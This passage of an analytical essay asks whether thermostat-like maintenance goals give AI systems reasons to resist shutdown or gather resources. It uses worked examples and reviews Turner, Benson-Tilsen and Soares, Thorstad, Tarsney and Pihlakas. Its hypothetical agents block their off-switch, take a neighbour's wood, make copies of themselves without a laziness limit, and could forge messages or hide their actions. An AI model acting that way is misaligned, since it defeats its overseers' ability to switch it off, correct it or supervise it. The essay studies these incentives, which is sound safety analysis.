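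Sourbut uses these terms to restate instrumental convergence. Each deliberation is one brief event with limited information and computing power. If a goal is too big for one deliberation, an action serves it better, other things being equal, if it leads to further deliberations directed at the same goal, and better still if those are more capable. Self-preservation, making copies, delegating, learning and gathering resources are all ways to arrange this. A maintenance goal is always too big for one deliberation, so the argument always applies to it. But Sourbut treats whether a given system will discover such actions, or be able to take them, as a separate question. In the terms used earlier, the argument gives the system reason to protect its future only in the weaker sense.

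The restatement also shows that resisting replacement is different from resisting shutdown. Suppose the tenant wants to replace a deliberating controller with a newer model, also set to 20 °C. The room will stay warm, perhaps more reliably, so if the old controller's goal is about the room, it has no reason to object and some reason to help. It would have reason to object if the new controller were going to be set to 17 °C, or if nothing were going to replace it.

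### A vine, a missile and a lookup table

These accounts differ on three hard cases: a climbing plant, a guided missile, and a lookup table that copies a planner by listing, for every possible series of sensor readings, the action the planner would have taken. The table below applies five of the accounts to these cases. Some entries are inferences, since not every author discussed every case.

| Account | Climbing plant | Guided missile | Lookup table |
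|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth and colleagues | Purposeful, not predictive | Purposeful, predictive if it aims ahead | Same class as the planner |
| Dennett | A few simple beliefs, where they help prediction | A few beliefs about the target | Same beliefs as the planner |
| Shepherd | Not an agent, as it forms no plans | Not an agent, as it forms no plans | Not an agent, as it forms no plans |
| Demski | Control | Control with a simple model | Control without search |
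| Sourbut | Weak deliberation | Reaction | Reaction |

The vine is evidence against the idea that deliberation alone makes a system dangerous. Sourbut points out that climbing plants send out searching tendrils, test them for support and light, and grow along the ones that do well. This is proposing and promoting, carried out by growth. *Biological agency* (2025) argues that feedback mechanisms shaped by natural selection explain organisms better than talk of agency does. A vine may grow again after a gardener cuts it back. On either description, though, it does nothing to stop an approaching gardener, because it proposes only places to grow and tests them only for support and light.

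A missile can resist interference with the variable it regulates without resisting any other kind. If the target swerves, the missile turns after it, countering each move the pilot makes to escape. But if its operators send a signal that switches off its guidance, the missile does nothing to block it, because its model includes the target's position and speed but not the operators or the signal.

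The lookup table suggests that a device can resist being unplugged without deliberating. If the planner would have locked the plug cover when the tenant came near, the table locks it too. Accounts based on behaviour get this right. For instance, *What does it mean to be an agent?* treats agency as an observable property of what a system does overall, which groups the table with the planner. Shepherd's and Sourbut's accounts group the table with the thermostat, although a tenant trying to reach the plug would find no difference between the table and the planner.

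No one could build a full table for a capable planner. Suppose its sensors distinguish ten temperatures and whether a person is near the plug, which makes 20 possible readings. If the planner's choice depends on an hour of readings taken once a minute, the table needs 20⁶⁰ rows, or about 10⁷⁸. But a planner that uses only the current reading needs 20 rows. Even then, one instruction to lock the cover when a person comes near would make the device hard to unplug. An engineer could also train a neural network to imitate a planner without storing every case.

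### Predicting resistance to shutdown

Feedback is a poor guide to whether a system will resist, because the thermostat, the vine and the AI in the flat all have feedback. Planning and internal search are better guides, but a chess program has both and does nothing to protect its power supply. Dennett's stance gives the right answer in all these cases if the observer already knows what the system can detect, what it can do and how well it reasons. It is probably the best of these accounts for forecasting, though most of the forecast comes from that knowledge.

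Sourbut's account is more useful for explaining where resistance comes from, with two changes. The options the system compares must include some that affect whether it stays on, and the process that promotes them must take account of that effect. The comparison also doesn't have to happen inside the device when it acts; with the lookup table, the planner made it beforehand. Demski notes that people very often produce effective controllers by search, so a controller that only reacts can carry the results of earlier selection.

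An ordinary thermostat passes both tests. It does not compare possible actions, and the engineer who chose its dead band weighed comfort against wear on the switch, not the chance that somebody would unplug it. The thermostat passes whether or not anyone calls 20 °C its goal.

The timing of the comparison also matters. A small table of reactions can defend only against the kinds of shutdown its makers covered, so a tenant who can't reach the plug may still be able to turn off the electricity at the fuse box. The AI in the flat can make the comparison again for each new situation, including a method of shutdown it has never encountered, such as the fuse box.

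## Planning ahead: when preventing future errors becomes self-protection

A thermostat that looks ahead could respond to a threat, such as someone reaching for the plug, before the room gets cold. Whether it would act to protect itself depends partly on how far ahead it looks.

### A switch that costs 5 points to block

In a made-up example, a heating regulator gets 1 point for each step it runs. Each step begins with a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good, after which it gets no more points. Before the first step, it can block the switch, which removes the risk but deducts 5 points. Using these numbers, it picks whichever plan has the higher expected score over the next H steps.

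If it blocks the switch, it scores H − 5. If it leaves the switch alone, the chance that it is still running on step t is 0.99^t, so its expected score is

0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^H = 99(1 − 0.99^H).

| Steps considered (H) | Leave the switch alone | Block the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 15 |
| 32 | 27.2 | 27 |
| 33 | 27.9 | 28 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 99.0 | 995 |

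Blocking the switch first becomes worthwhile at H = 33. The benefit grows quickly after that, because a regulator that is switched off early also loses every later step. If blocking takes away c points and the risk of being switched off is a small p per step, leaving the switch alone loses roughly pH²/2 points, so blocking becomes worthwhile at a horizon of about √(2c/p). That horizon rises to 102 steps if the risk is 0.1% per step instead of 1%, or to 120 steps if blocking takes away 50 points instead of 5.

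If the regulator doesn't block the switch, its expected score never exceeds 99, however long the horizon. A regulator that looks ahead without limit would therefore accept any finite loss of score to block the switch, which is the real basis for the worry about endless goals. But the horizon is how far ahead the regulator looks, and it can be much shorter than the regulator's time in service. A regulator that looks 20 steps ahead and recalculates at every step gets the same answer each time and never blocks the switch, even if it stays in service for 10,000 steps. If it looks 33 steps ahead, it blocks the switch immediately.

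The incentive to block the switch also depends on what the regulator earns points for. If it earns them for a warm room, and another device would take over the heating, leaving the switch alone is worth H and blocking it is worth H − 5, so blocking loses 5 points at any horizon. If the other device has only a 90% chance of working, a switch-off loses a tenth as many points on average as it would with no other device, and blocking becomes worthwhile at 120 steps.

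The incentive also disappears if the regulator cannot block. A regulator that can only set the heater might predict perfectly that the tenant will switch it off at six, but the most it could do is warm the room a little more beforehand. And if its model leaves out the switch, the model predicts a score of H without blocking, so the regulator has no reason to block even if it can.

A designer could instead award a point for every step after a switch-off, as if the room were still warm. That removes the regulator's reason to block a switch-off, but it can create a reason to cause one. If the heating fails on three steps in a hundred, the regulator earns an average of 0.97 points a step while running and 1 point a step while off. Over a hundred steps, it could gain up to 3 points by annoying the tenant into switching it off immediately.

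### Taking wood from the neighbour's shed

The power-seeking argument predicts both staying on and gathering resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the second. Its universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each. Resources determine which actions are available, and actions can use up resources or produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total score.

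The agent is *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region gets the same score. A *cheap lunch* is a way of acting in a region that yields new resources and has no permanent cost. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to make but later pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about regions with a cheap lunch:

- If the agent is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves unused, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
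- If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- The same is true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is bigger than the most it could lose there.

The proofs are short, because extra resources can't hurt an agent that is free to leave them unused.

To apply this to upkeep, suppose the AI in the flat heats with wood. It scores 1 point for each of the winter's 100 nights on which the flat is warm, and it has enough wood for 60. The model scores only final states, so the final state has to include a count of warm nights. The neighbour's shed holds enough wood for the other 40 nights. If the AI is indifferent to the shed, every optimal strategy takes wood from it. If leaving the shed full is also worth up to 30 points to the AI, it still takes wood,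 because the extra warm nights are worth 40. If leaving the shed full is worth up to 50 points, the theorem no longer applies.

Now suppose the AI has enough wood of its own for all 100 nights. Its score is already at its maximum, so more wood can't raise it. Only the first theorem still applies, and it is much weaker, because leaving the shed alone is also optimal. An AI with a maintenance goal can therefore reach a point where more resources don't help. This conclusion depends on the AI knowing how long the winter will be, and it would change if the goal required certainty.

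The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example is much greedier. Its universe is made of bits, and its goal is to make as many of them as possible 1. It can gain one unit of energy by burning a bit, which permanently ruins it, or spend one unit to flip a bit. If enough zeros elsewhere need flipping, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it is indifferent to. If it cares about a region, it leaves at most one zero there, flipping or burning the others.

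Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from this that a powerful agent indifferent to the region where people live would trade with them only while it gained more by trading than by taking. The asteroid belt has more energy than the Earth, but that would not protect people much, because the agent could use both. Anyone who thinks the agent would leave people alone has to show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the Earth.

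These conclusions assume an agent that finds the best of all possible strategies, so it must be more or less omniscient. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can't show when a more limited agent would start behaving like this. They also place the agent outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent shutdown only crudely, for instance as a region whose state takes away all the agent's useful actions.

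### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) deals with shutdown more directly. It uses *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states. The agent's current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state, and each state carries a reward. A *policy* specifies the agent's action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to the agent by a discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1.

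They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there. In symbols,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in state s, V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state in which it can stay, or from which it can move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

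Their theorems show that certain actions are optimal for "most" reward functions, in a special sense of "most". The rewards in a reward function can be reassigned among the states in different ways. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

For example, suppose a heating agent can either shut down for good or keep running and settle on keeping the room cold, comfortable or hot. It maximizes only its long-run average reward. If the four outcomes have four different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so the best policy avoids shutdown in the other 18. With 99 ways to keep running, the best policy would avoid shutdown in 99% of the possible assignments.

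Turner and colleagues prove the general version for agents that maximise average reward. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a state they can't leave. This holds for most reward functions in Pac-Man, including ones unlike the real score, because dying ends the game and rules out thousands of other places to end up. A related theorem covers every discount rate but requires a stricter symmetry, in which the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after the other.

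The emphasis on average reward matters for upkeep because it gives the agent an unlimited horizon. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward. In the switch example, a regulator that has no fixed horizon but discounts later points blocks the switch only if γ is about 0.96 or higher.

Turner and colleagues note that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why optimal policies would disempower others. A chapter of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a 2023 argument by Krakovna and Kramar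 that an agent whose learned goal is compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation.

### What the counting shows

Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't show that AI systems would disempower humanity. Avoiding shutdown is different from seeking that much power. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people could not easily stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why the system would try. In the switch example, the regulator gives up 5 points to block the switch and then goes back to heating the room. The theorem also defines "power" as being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wanted to save whales would seek too.

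His second objection is that the result is too easy to reverse. A designer could replace the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the heating example, 12 dream states and 3 ways of running make 15 outcomes, and a dream state has the highest reward in 80% of the assignments, so most agents would choose to leave the heating and count sheep forever. If this reasoning is accepted, the shutdown problem has an easy solution. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as essentially one outcome, but that means giving up the counting of states on which the original theorem depends.

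Thorstad's last objection seems to me the most important, or would if one had to choose.

An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most ways of reassigning its rewards would favour staying on. The number of such reassignments matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values, and training doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each further crime adds to the number of reassignments that favour crime, but none of this makes him more likely to have turned out a criminal.

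In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an agent's desires might be random and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. In a one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either. In other decisions, the agent tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. For a novel and disruptive agent, staying alive might even leave more to chance than dying.

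The best reply to this scepticism is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems assume too much about agents' goals and environments. His framework allows any decision tree with a finite number of steps and any way of scoring the final outcomes, though he assumes that the agent maximises its expected score. He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by a random scoring that favours no outcome in advance and rules none out. Under these assumptions, power is useful for most goals on several definitions of power.

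Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power can rank every pair of options, which limits this result. For instance, control of the boiler and control of the windows are useful for different things, so one can't say which gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Control of everything in the building gives it more power than either. He therefore thinks the result is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power than for others.

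This does not show that trained agents have random goals. Tarsney's case for concern depends instead on the further premise that people would find it hard to be very confident, before using a new agent, that its training had removed the tendency. He is unsure how hard that will be. His reply therefore upholds the claim that power is widely useful, but leaves much of Thorstad's objection about actual agents unanswered.

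For upkeep, though, we mostly don't need to count goals, because we know the goal. If the room goes cold whenever the regulator is off, and the regulator gives credit only for a warm room, then shutdown scores badly and we can calculate directly whether blocking it would score better. Thorstad's point about random values doesn't reduce the concern here, since the designer chose this goal deliberately. His point about degree still applies, because the calculation justifies only blocking one switch.

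### Reducing a risk and minimising it

The opening post of a forum discussion about *homeostatic agents* suggested that many agents are less dangerous than the theory of maximisers implies. A homeostatic agent has several drives, each of which turns on when something is out of range and off when it is back. When the agent is short of water, it earns money, buys water and stops. People can predict when it might turn against them, for example if they stand between it and the water. A maximiser might cooperate for decades and then betray its partners for a tiny gain in the distant future.

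One participant replied that if a homeostatic agent tries to lower the chance that it will be out of balance in future, it is in effect a maximiser. If it doesn't, the participant argued, it is weak, because powerful agents are those that can steer distant parts of the world towards a target.

The original poster answered the first half by distinguishing between reducing a risk and minimising it. The agent might act only when it predicts that a variable will leave its acceptable range, and stop once it predicts that the variable will stay within it.

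Suppose a regulator looks 50 steps ahead and tolerates a 10% chance of being switched off in that time. If the risk is 1% per step, the chance over 50 steps is 39%, so the regulator acts. If each guard it puts on the switch halves the risk per step, one guard lowers the chance over 50 steps to 22%, two to 12% and three to 6%. The regulator then stops, because 6% is below its limit. A system that minimised the chance of being switched off would keep adding guards if they took no resources.

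The reply is right that this is not maximisation, and the limit greatly affects how many resources the agent would take. But the limit doesn't make the agent safe to switch off. Three guards already obstruct the tenant, whereas a regulator with a 40% risk threshold would have added none. Safety depends on the threshold the designer sets and the length of the window. If the window had no end, the cumulative risk from even a tiny constant hazard would eventually exceed any threshold below 100%.

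The two sides also disagreed about whether training would produce agents like this. The critic thought a very capable agent with modest drives would have to be designed deliberately, because crude selection would not give it advanced skills. The author offered people as a counterexample. A landlord lets a flat for money that he wants for food, status and so on, and would presumably stop if he had enough of everything money can buy. The critic answered that people do pursue money, power and security, and that those who don't tend to accomplish little. Neither had evidence that would settle the question for trained AI systems.

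Like the lookup table that copies a planner, a device can prevent a future failure by using predictions that somebody made beforehand. Engineers use this method all the time, so an agent that doesn't try to lower its future risks isn't necessarily weak, contrary to the other half of the dilemma.

### Braking before the wall

Some conditions are impossible to maintain by waiting for an error. A car travels towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs a distance of

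v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m

to stop. If it starts braking 35 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 7 m/s. A rule like a thermostat's, which brakes when the car is within 1 m of the wall, barely slows it at all, and it hits at 19.7 m/s.

A thermostat can respond late because the heater can still warm up a room that is half a degree too cold. Upkeep needs foresight when an error is irreversible, or when correcting it takes longer than the time between the first sign of trouble and the failure.

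Even so, the car doesn't have to plan. It can follow the rule "brake when the distance reaches v²/2a", which needs only its present speed and its distance from the wall. An engineer did the planning by working out the formula before the car was on the road. But the rule can fail if the engineer's assumptions are wrong. If rain halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop, and a car that still brakes at 40 m hits the wall at 14 m/s.

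The general form of this idea is the *viability kernel*. A designer first specifies the acceptable states. The kernel is the set of starting states from which at least one way of using the controls keeps the system acceptable forever. For the car, the acceptable states are those in which it has not hit the wall, and the kernel is every combination of speed and distance with

d ≥ v²/2a.

A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is already outside the kernel and will crash whatever it does, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. A controller that keeps the car inside the kernel can take any action in the interior and has to intervene only at the edge, so it doesn't need to keep moving the car further from the wall. That makes it a good mathematical counterpart of a maintenance goal.

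Computing a kernel is often impractical. With 100 possible values for each variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 states to check, and one with six has a trillion. A kernel also doesn't specify what to do once the system is outside it.

More worryingly, the kernel can create the same incentive as in the switch example. Suppose an engineer requires the room to stay warm in winter whatever the tenant does, and the tenant can switch the heating off for good. If the controller can only set the heater, the kernel is empty, since the tenant can always make the room cold. If the controller can also block the switch, the kernel consists of the states in which it has blocked the switch or still has time to. An engineer who designed the controller from this kernel would give it a rule to block the switch when the tenant comes near, and the device would resist shutdown without any planning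 of its own. To avoid this, the engineer has to stop counting the tenant as a disturbance or accept a cold room when the tenant has switched the heating off.

*Control barrier functions* turn a safe boundary into a limit on what a controller may do at each moment. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and requires that

dh/dt ≥ −kh,

where k is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. For the car, let h = d − v²/2a and k = 1 per second. If u is how hard the car brakes, the condition works out as

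u ≥ 5(1 − h/v).

At 20 m/s, the car may hold its speed when it is 60 m from the wall, must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 50 m, and must brake as hard as it can at 40 m. A driver or another controller can choose anything within these limits, and the barrier intervenes only when the choice would break them.

Applying the barrier takes only the present state and one inequality, so the controller doesn't compare possible futures while the car is moving. But somebody has to find a suitable h, which is hard for complicated systems, and the model behind it has to be accurate. Two barriers can also conflict. If a lorry is so close behind that the car must not brake harder than 3 m/s², but avoiding the wall requires at least 5, no level of braking satisfies both. The barriers don't include a judgment about which collision would be worse, so the designer has to decide that separately.

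### Predictive control of the heating

*Model predictive control* looks ahead while it runs. At each step, the controller uses a what-if model to predict the results of different sequences of outputs over a fixed window. It picks the best sequence, applies only the first output, then measures again and repeats the process with the window moved forward. Engineers use this method in chemical plants and to heat buildings.

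Suppose the heated room from the earlier examples must stay between 19 and 21 °C, and the controller normally keeps it at 20 °C. It is 0 °C outside, and the forecast is for 90 minutes at −30 °C. Even with the heater at full power, a room that starts the cold spell at 20 °C falls below 19 °C after about 63 minutes. If it starts at 20.5 °C, it stays just above 19 °C until the cold spell is over. The heater therefore has to start warming the room about 15 minutes before the cold spell begins.

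A thermostat can't warm the room in advance, and neither can a predictive controller with a one-hour window. When the cold spell begins, that controller predicts that the room will be at 19.05 °C an hour later, which is still acceptable. By the time it predicts a violation, the heater is already at full power. A controller with a two-hour window predicts the violation early enough to warm the room beforehand.

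This controller has lookahead and a task that never ends, but it does nothing to protect itself because its model doesn't include its own power supply and it can only set the heater. It is the clearest example of adding lookahead to a thermostat without any of the other changes. It can't prepare for events beyond its planning horizon or outside its model, such as a tenant leaving a window open, and a bad forecast can make it heat the room unnecessarily.

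A short window can fail as a safeguard because designers often assign a value to the state at the end of the window to stand for everything that comes later. In the switch example, a regulator with a 20-step window leaves the switch alone because doing so is worth 18.0 points and blocking it is worth 15. Suppose its designer adds 20 points for still being in service at the end, to discourage it from wearing out the equipment. If the regulator doesn't block the switch, it has an 82% chance of getting those points, so leaving the switch alone is now worth 34.4 points and blocking it is worth 35. The regulator therefore blocks the switch, even though its window is still 20 steps long.

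## Wider threats, more actions and the demand for certainty

Besides lookahead, a designer could give a thermostat a longer list of dangers, more ways to act, a demand for certainty, or a different condition to maintain. Each change is fairly harmless in the heated room until it is combined with others.

### From frost to the owner's plans

A frost or a power cut could make the room cold this winter. The tenant might also turn off the heating at the wall, a budget cut might leave the electricity bill unpaid, or the owner might close the building. An ordinary thermostat responds to all of these by calling for heat once the room has cooled, which helps only against the frost.

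Suppose an engineer widens only the threat model. The controller can now read the weather forecast, the accounts and the owner's email, and it classifies all five events as dangers, but its only output is still the heater. In October it detects that the owner plans to close the building in January. No heater setting makes that less likely, so the controller runs the heater as before.

The later threats differ from frost and power cuts because they are decisions that people may be entitled to make. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) offers a way to separate the two by distinguishing the source of disturbance, D, from a controller, C, who chooses the target. The regulator receives information from both. If it regulates perfectly, C gets whatever outcome C chooses, regardless of D. Better regulation therefore gives more control to the person who sets the dial.

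A tenant who turns the dial to 17 °C is acting as C, and one who leaves a window open is acting as D, the disturbance. Turning off the heating at the wall could count as either. If the engineer treats it as a disturbance, a better regulator will make the wall switch less effective.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* relates the disturbances that a regulator faces to the responses it needs. He sets it out as a game in which one player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. The law has a condition: under any single response, different disturbances must lead to different outcomes. With r disturbances and c responses, the number of different outcomes then cannot be less than

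r/c.

We can apply this to the room by considering eight outdoor temperatures and a heater that can run steadily at either of two outputs. The table shows the temperature, in °C, at which the room settles in each case.

| Outdoor temperature | −15 | −10 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room at output 0.25 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Room at output 0.75 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |

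The condition holds because each output produces any given room temperature on at most one of the eight days. With two outputs, a temperature can therefore occur on at most two days, so there must be at least four different temperatures over the eight days. The regulator can reach that minimum by using an output of 0.75 on the four colder days and 0.25 on the four warmer ones, which gives 15, 20, 25 and 30 °C. Holding the room at 20 °C on all eight days requires eight outputs, from 0 to 0.875 in steps of 0.125. The disturbances have a variety of 3 bits, of which two outputs remove 1 bit and leave 2.

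An on-off thermostat has only two outputs, but it can cope with any ordinary weather without breaking this law because it can switch many times while the weather stays the same. Each pattern of switching counts as a response under the law, and a thermostat that can be either on or off in each minute has 2⁶⁰ possible patterns per hour. All temperatures in its dead band also count as equally good, which merges many outcomes into one.

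The condition can also fail in a way that helps the regulator. Suppose thick walls even out the weather so that, at any given output, the eight outdoor temperatures produce only four room temperatures, with two outdoor temperatures leading to each. Four responses are then enough to hold the room at 20 °C. Ashby compares a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blow almost harmless, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch and parry each thrust. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes this kind of passive buffering in its statement of the law. It rejects the popular version in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its surroundings. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids many poisons.

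With those qualifications, the law explains why a longer list of threats leads to more ways of acting. A battery can keep the heater running through a power cut, but it can't pay an overdue bill. If the owner plans to close the building, about the only responses that would work are persuading the owner, taking the owner to court or buying the building. If a designer wants the room to stay warm through all of these, and no passive measure will do, the regulator needs more ways to act, including ways to influence people.

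Some responses also counter threats the designer didn't intend them to. A battery installed against power cuts will keep the heater running when the tenant pulls the plug, so the heating becomes harder to turn off even if the threat model doesn't include the tenant. An electrician could avoid this by fitting a switch between the battery and the heater.

Principia Cybernetica Web advises designers to maximise a system's internal variety, because the disturbances it could meet are unlimited. This is reasonable when the only disturbances are bad weather and broken parts. But if they include the tenant's decisions, following the advice would give the system as many ways as possible to overrule her.

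### Money, messages and code

A larger action space does not make a thermostat seek power if it only reacts to the temperature. Suppose an engineer connects one to a fuel supplier, and it orders 100 litres of heating oil for every hour that it reads below 19.5 °C. If the sensor sticks at 15 °C at six on a Friday evening, the thermostat will have ordered 6,200 litres by eight on Monday morning. The fault is the same as in an ordinary thermostat with a stuck sensor, but because this one can buy oil, its owner might think it was hoarding.

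Unlike an extra heater, money, messages and code each give the controller a large number of possible actions. A ten-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words can take 10³⁰ forms, so choosing one takes about 100 bits, whereas choosing a response to one of eight threats takes at most 3. Most of those messages are nonsense, but the rest include a polite request for an electrician, a forged letter from the landlord and a threatening note. A designer who adds email so that the controller can report a fault makes all of them possible, when a button that sends one fixed report would have been enough.

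An open action space also makes it harder for people to see what the regulator is doing. Ashby points out that good regulation blocks information. In a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn, nobody can tell that it is getting hot outside, and a skilled provider's family may go through hard times without noticing. A steady 20 °C looks the same whether the AI turned up the heater during a frost or got round a budget cut by taking money from the repairs fund. To supervise the AI, the tenant needs a record of its actions as well as a thermometer.

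Whether a regulator with all these options uses the harmful ones depends partly on whether it needs them to reach its target. Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, an April 2025 instalment of a blog series on psychology and cybernetics, argues that agents built to reduce errors seek power mainly when they can't correct an error with the means they have. On the night at −30 °C, a capable agent of this kind would look for a second heater, but if it already had one, it would just heat the room. The blog's evidence is that people, dogs and squid don't spend every spare moment gathering resources. But this is evidence about animals with many needs and limited foresight, and people do buy insurance and maintain armies. It supports the narrower claim that an agent that reduces errors can stop gathering resources, but doesn't show when a particular agent will.

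### When enough is never certain enough

A demand for certainty has little effect on its own if the controller can set only the heater. Suppose gusts and forecasting errors scatter the room's temperature around the controller's target with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the target is 20 °C and the errors are normally distributed, the room is between 19 and 21 °C about 95% of the time, and no other target does better. If the owner demands 99%, the controller cannot comply unless somebody reduces the standard deviation to 0.39 °C, for instance by fitting better windows. The demand therefore gives a designer, or an AI that can order windows, a reason to change more than the heater setting.

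An agent with enough ways to act may never satisfy the demand for certainty. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always prefers becoming more certain that there are ten to stopping. Making ten paperclips is a modest-looking achievement goal, but it behaves like a maintenance goal if the agent maximises the probability of success, because the agent never stops checking. Under the same demand, an AI with the maintenance goal of keeping a room warm can doubt both whether the room is warm now and whether it will be warm next year.

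How many safeguards an AI installs depends on the effort and resources they take. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the room gets too cold at some point this winter, and each safeguard halves the remaining risk. Four safeguards bring the probability of success above 99%, seven bring it above 99.9%, and ten bring it above 99.99%, but no number of them brings it to 100%. If safeguards take no effort or resources, an AI that maximises this probability never stops installing them. If a successful winter is worth 1 point and each safeguard deducts 0.001, an AI that maximises its expected score stops at six, because a seventh would raise the probability of success by less than 0.0008.

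So the deduction for each safeguard, or a threshold at which the AI counts the probability as high enough, limits the AI's effort, rather than the bounded temperature range. A more capable AI may find safeguards easier to install, and would then add more of them in pursuit of the same goal.

### Homeostatic goals and a hundred paperclips

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, makes the case for building the limit into the goals. He proposes AI systems with several goals at once, each with its own target, where too much counts against the system as well as too little. One simple version of the score subtracts a weighted, squared deviation for each goal:

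score = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ*)²,

where xᵢ is the current value, xᵢ* is the target and wᵢ is the weight. Warming a room from 10 to 11 °C gains 19 points (at a weight of 1), but warming it from 19 to 20 °C gains only 1. The system therefore works on whatever is furthest from its target, and when everything is close enough it can "settle to rest".

Pihlakas argues that such a system should also be easier to interrupt. Its designers assume that its targets may change, so it has less reason to plan far ahead, and once in balance it has no strong incentive to stop someone from giving it a new task. He adds that safety goals need limits too, or an AI might devote the universe's resources to verifying that it is completely safe.

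He acknowledges several open problems. A target the system cannot reach may take up all its attention, as heating the room would on the −30 °C night, so the system has to be able to give up on it. He also concedes that instrumental objectives such as accumulating money and "building guarantees against future risks" can still be unbounded. For these he proposes diminishing returns, so that each further guarantee is worth less than the one before and other objectives take priority.

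That concession matters greatly for upkeep, and the squared penalty can make the problem worse. Suppose the room is at exactly 20 °C, but there is a 1% chance that someone shuts down the heating and the room falls to 0 °C. A system that responds only to the present deviation does nothing. A system that looks ahead and averages over possible outcomes calculates an expected penalty of 0.01 × 20² = 4 points. Keeping the room 2 °C off target all the time would incur the same penalty, so the system would accept a permanent deviation of almost 2 °C to remove the risk. If the penalty were proportional to the deviation, the equivalent would be only 0.2 °C. Squaring gives the system a stronger incentive to prevent large failures in any goal, including those caused by a shutdown.

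One commenter on the post raised a different objection, using the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is also "lazy", meaning it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin just to make it slightly more likely that the bin holds exactly 100 paperclips. But it could rent a server, copy its own code with the laziness removed, and let the copy guard the bin. The commenter argued that giving the AI other goals doesn't help, because it can pursue those goals while the copy builds the fortress.

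The heated room example shows how strong this objection is. With six safeguards, the lazy AI's score is 1 − 0.0016 − 0.006, or about 0.992. If making an industrious copy takes as much effort as one safeguard and removes nearly all the risk, the score rises to about 0.999, so the AI makes the copy. It would do so as long as copying took less effort than about seven and a half safeguards. A threshold may not prevent this either. If the AI needs only a 99% chance of success, it can install four safeguards or make one copy, and making the copy is less work. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about an AI that stops when the job is done. Such an AI might find building "a harder-working mind" to do the job about as easy as doing it itself.

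Pihlakas replied that this could plausibly happen. He regards an understanding of homeostasis as necessary but not sufficient for safe AI. He disputed the assumption that making the copy has no downside, and said that nobody should give a powerful agent a single goal. The main agent would be responsible for whatever the copy did, and both should consider the harm to the main agent's other goals and the diminishing returns from ever stronger walls. He also questioned the task itself, since whoever asked for 100 paperclips probably expects to take them away.

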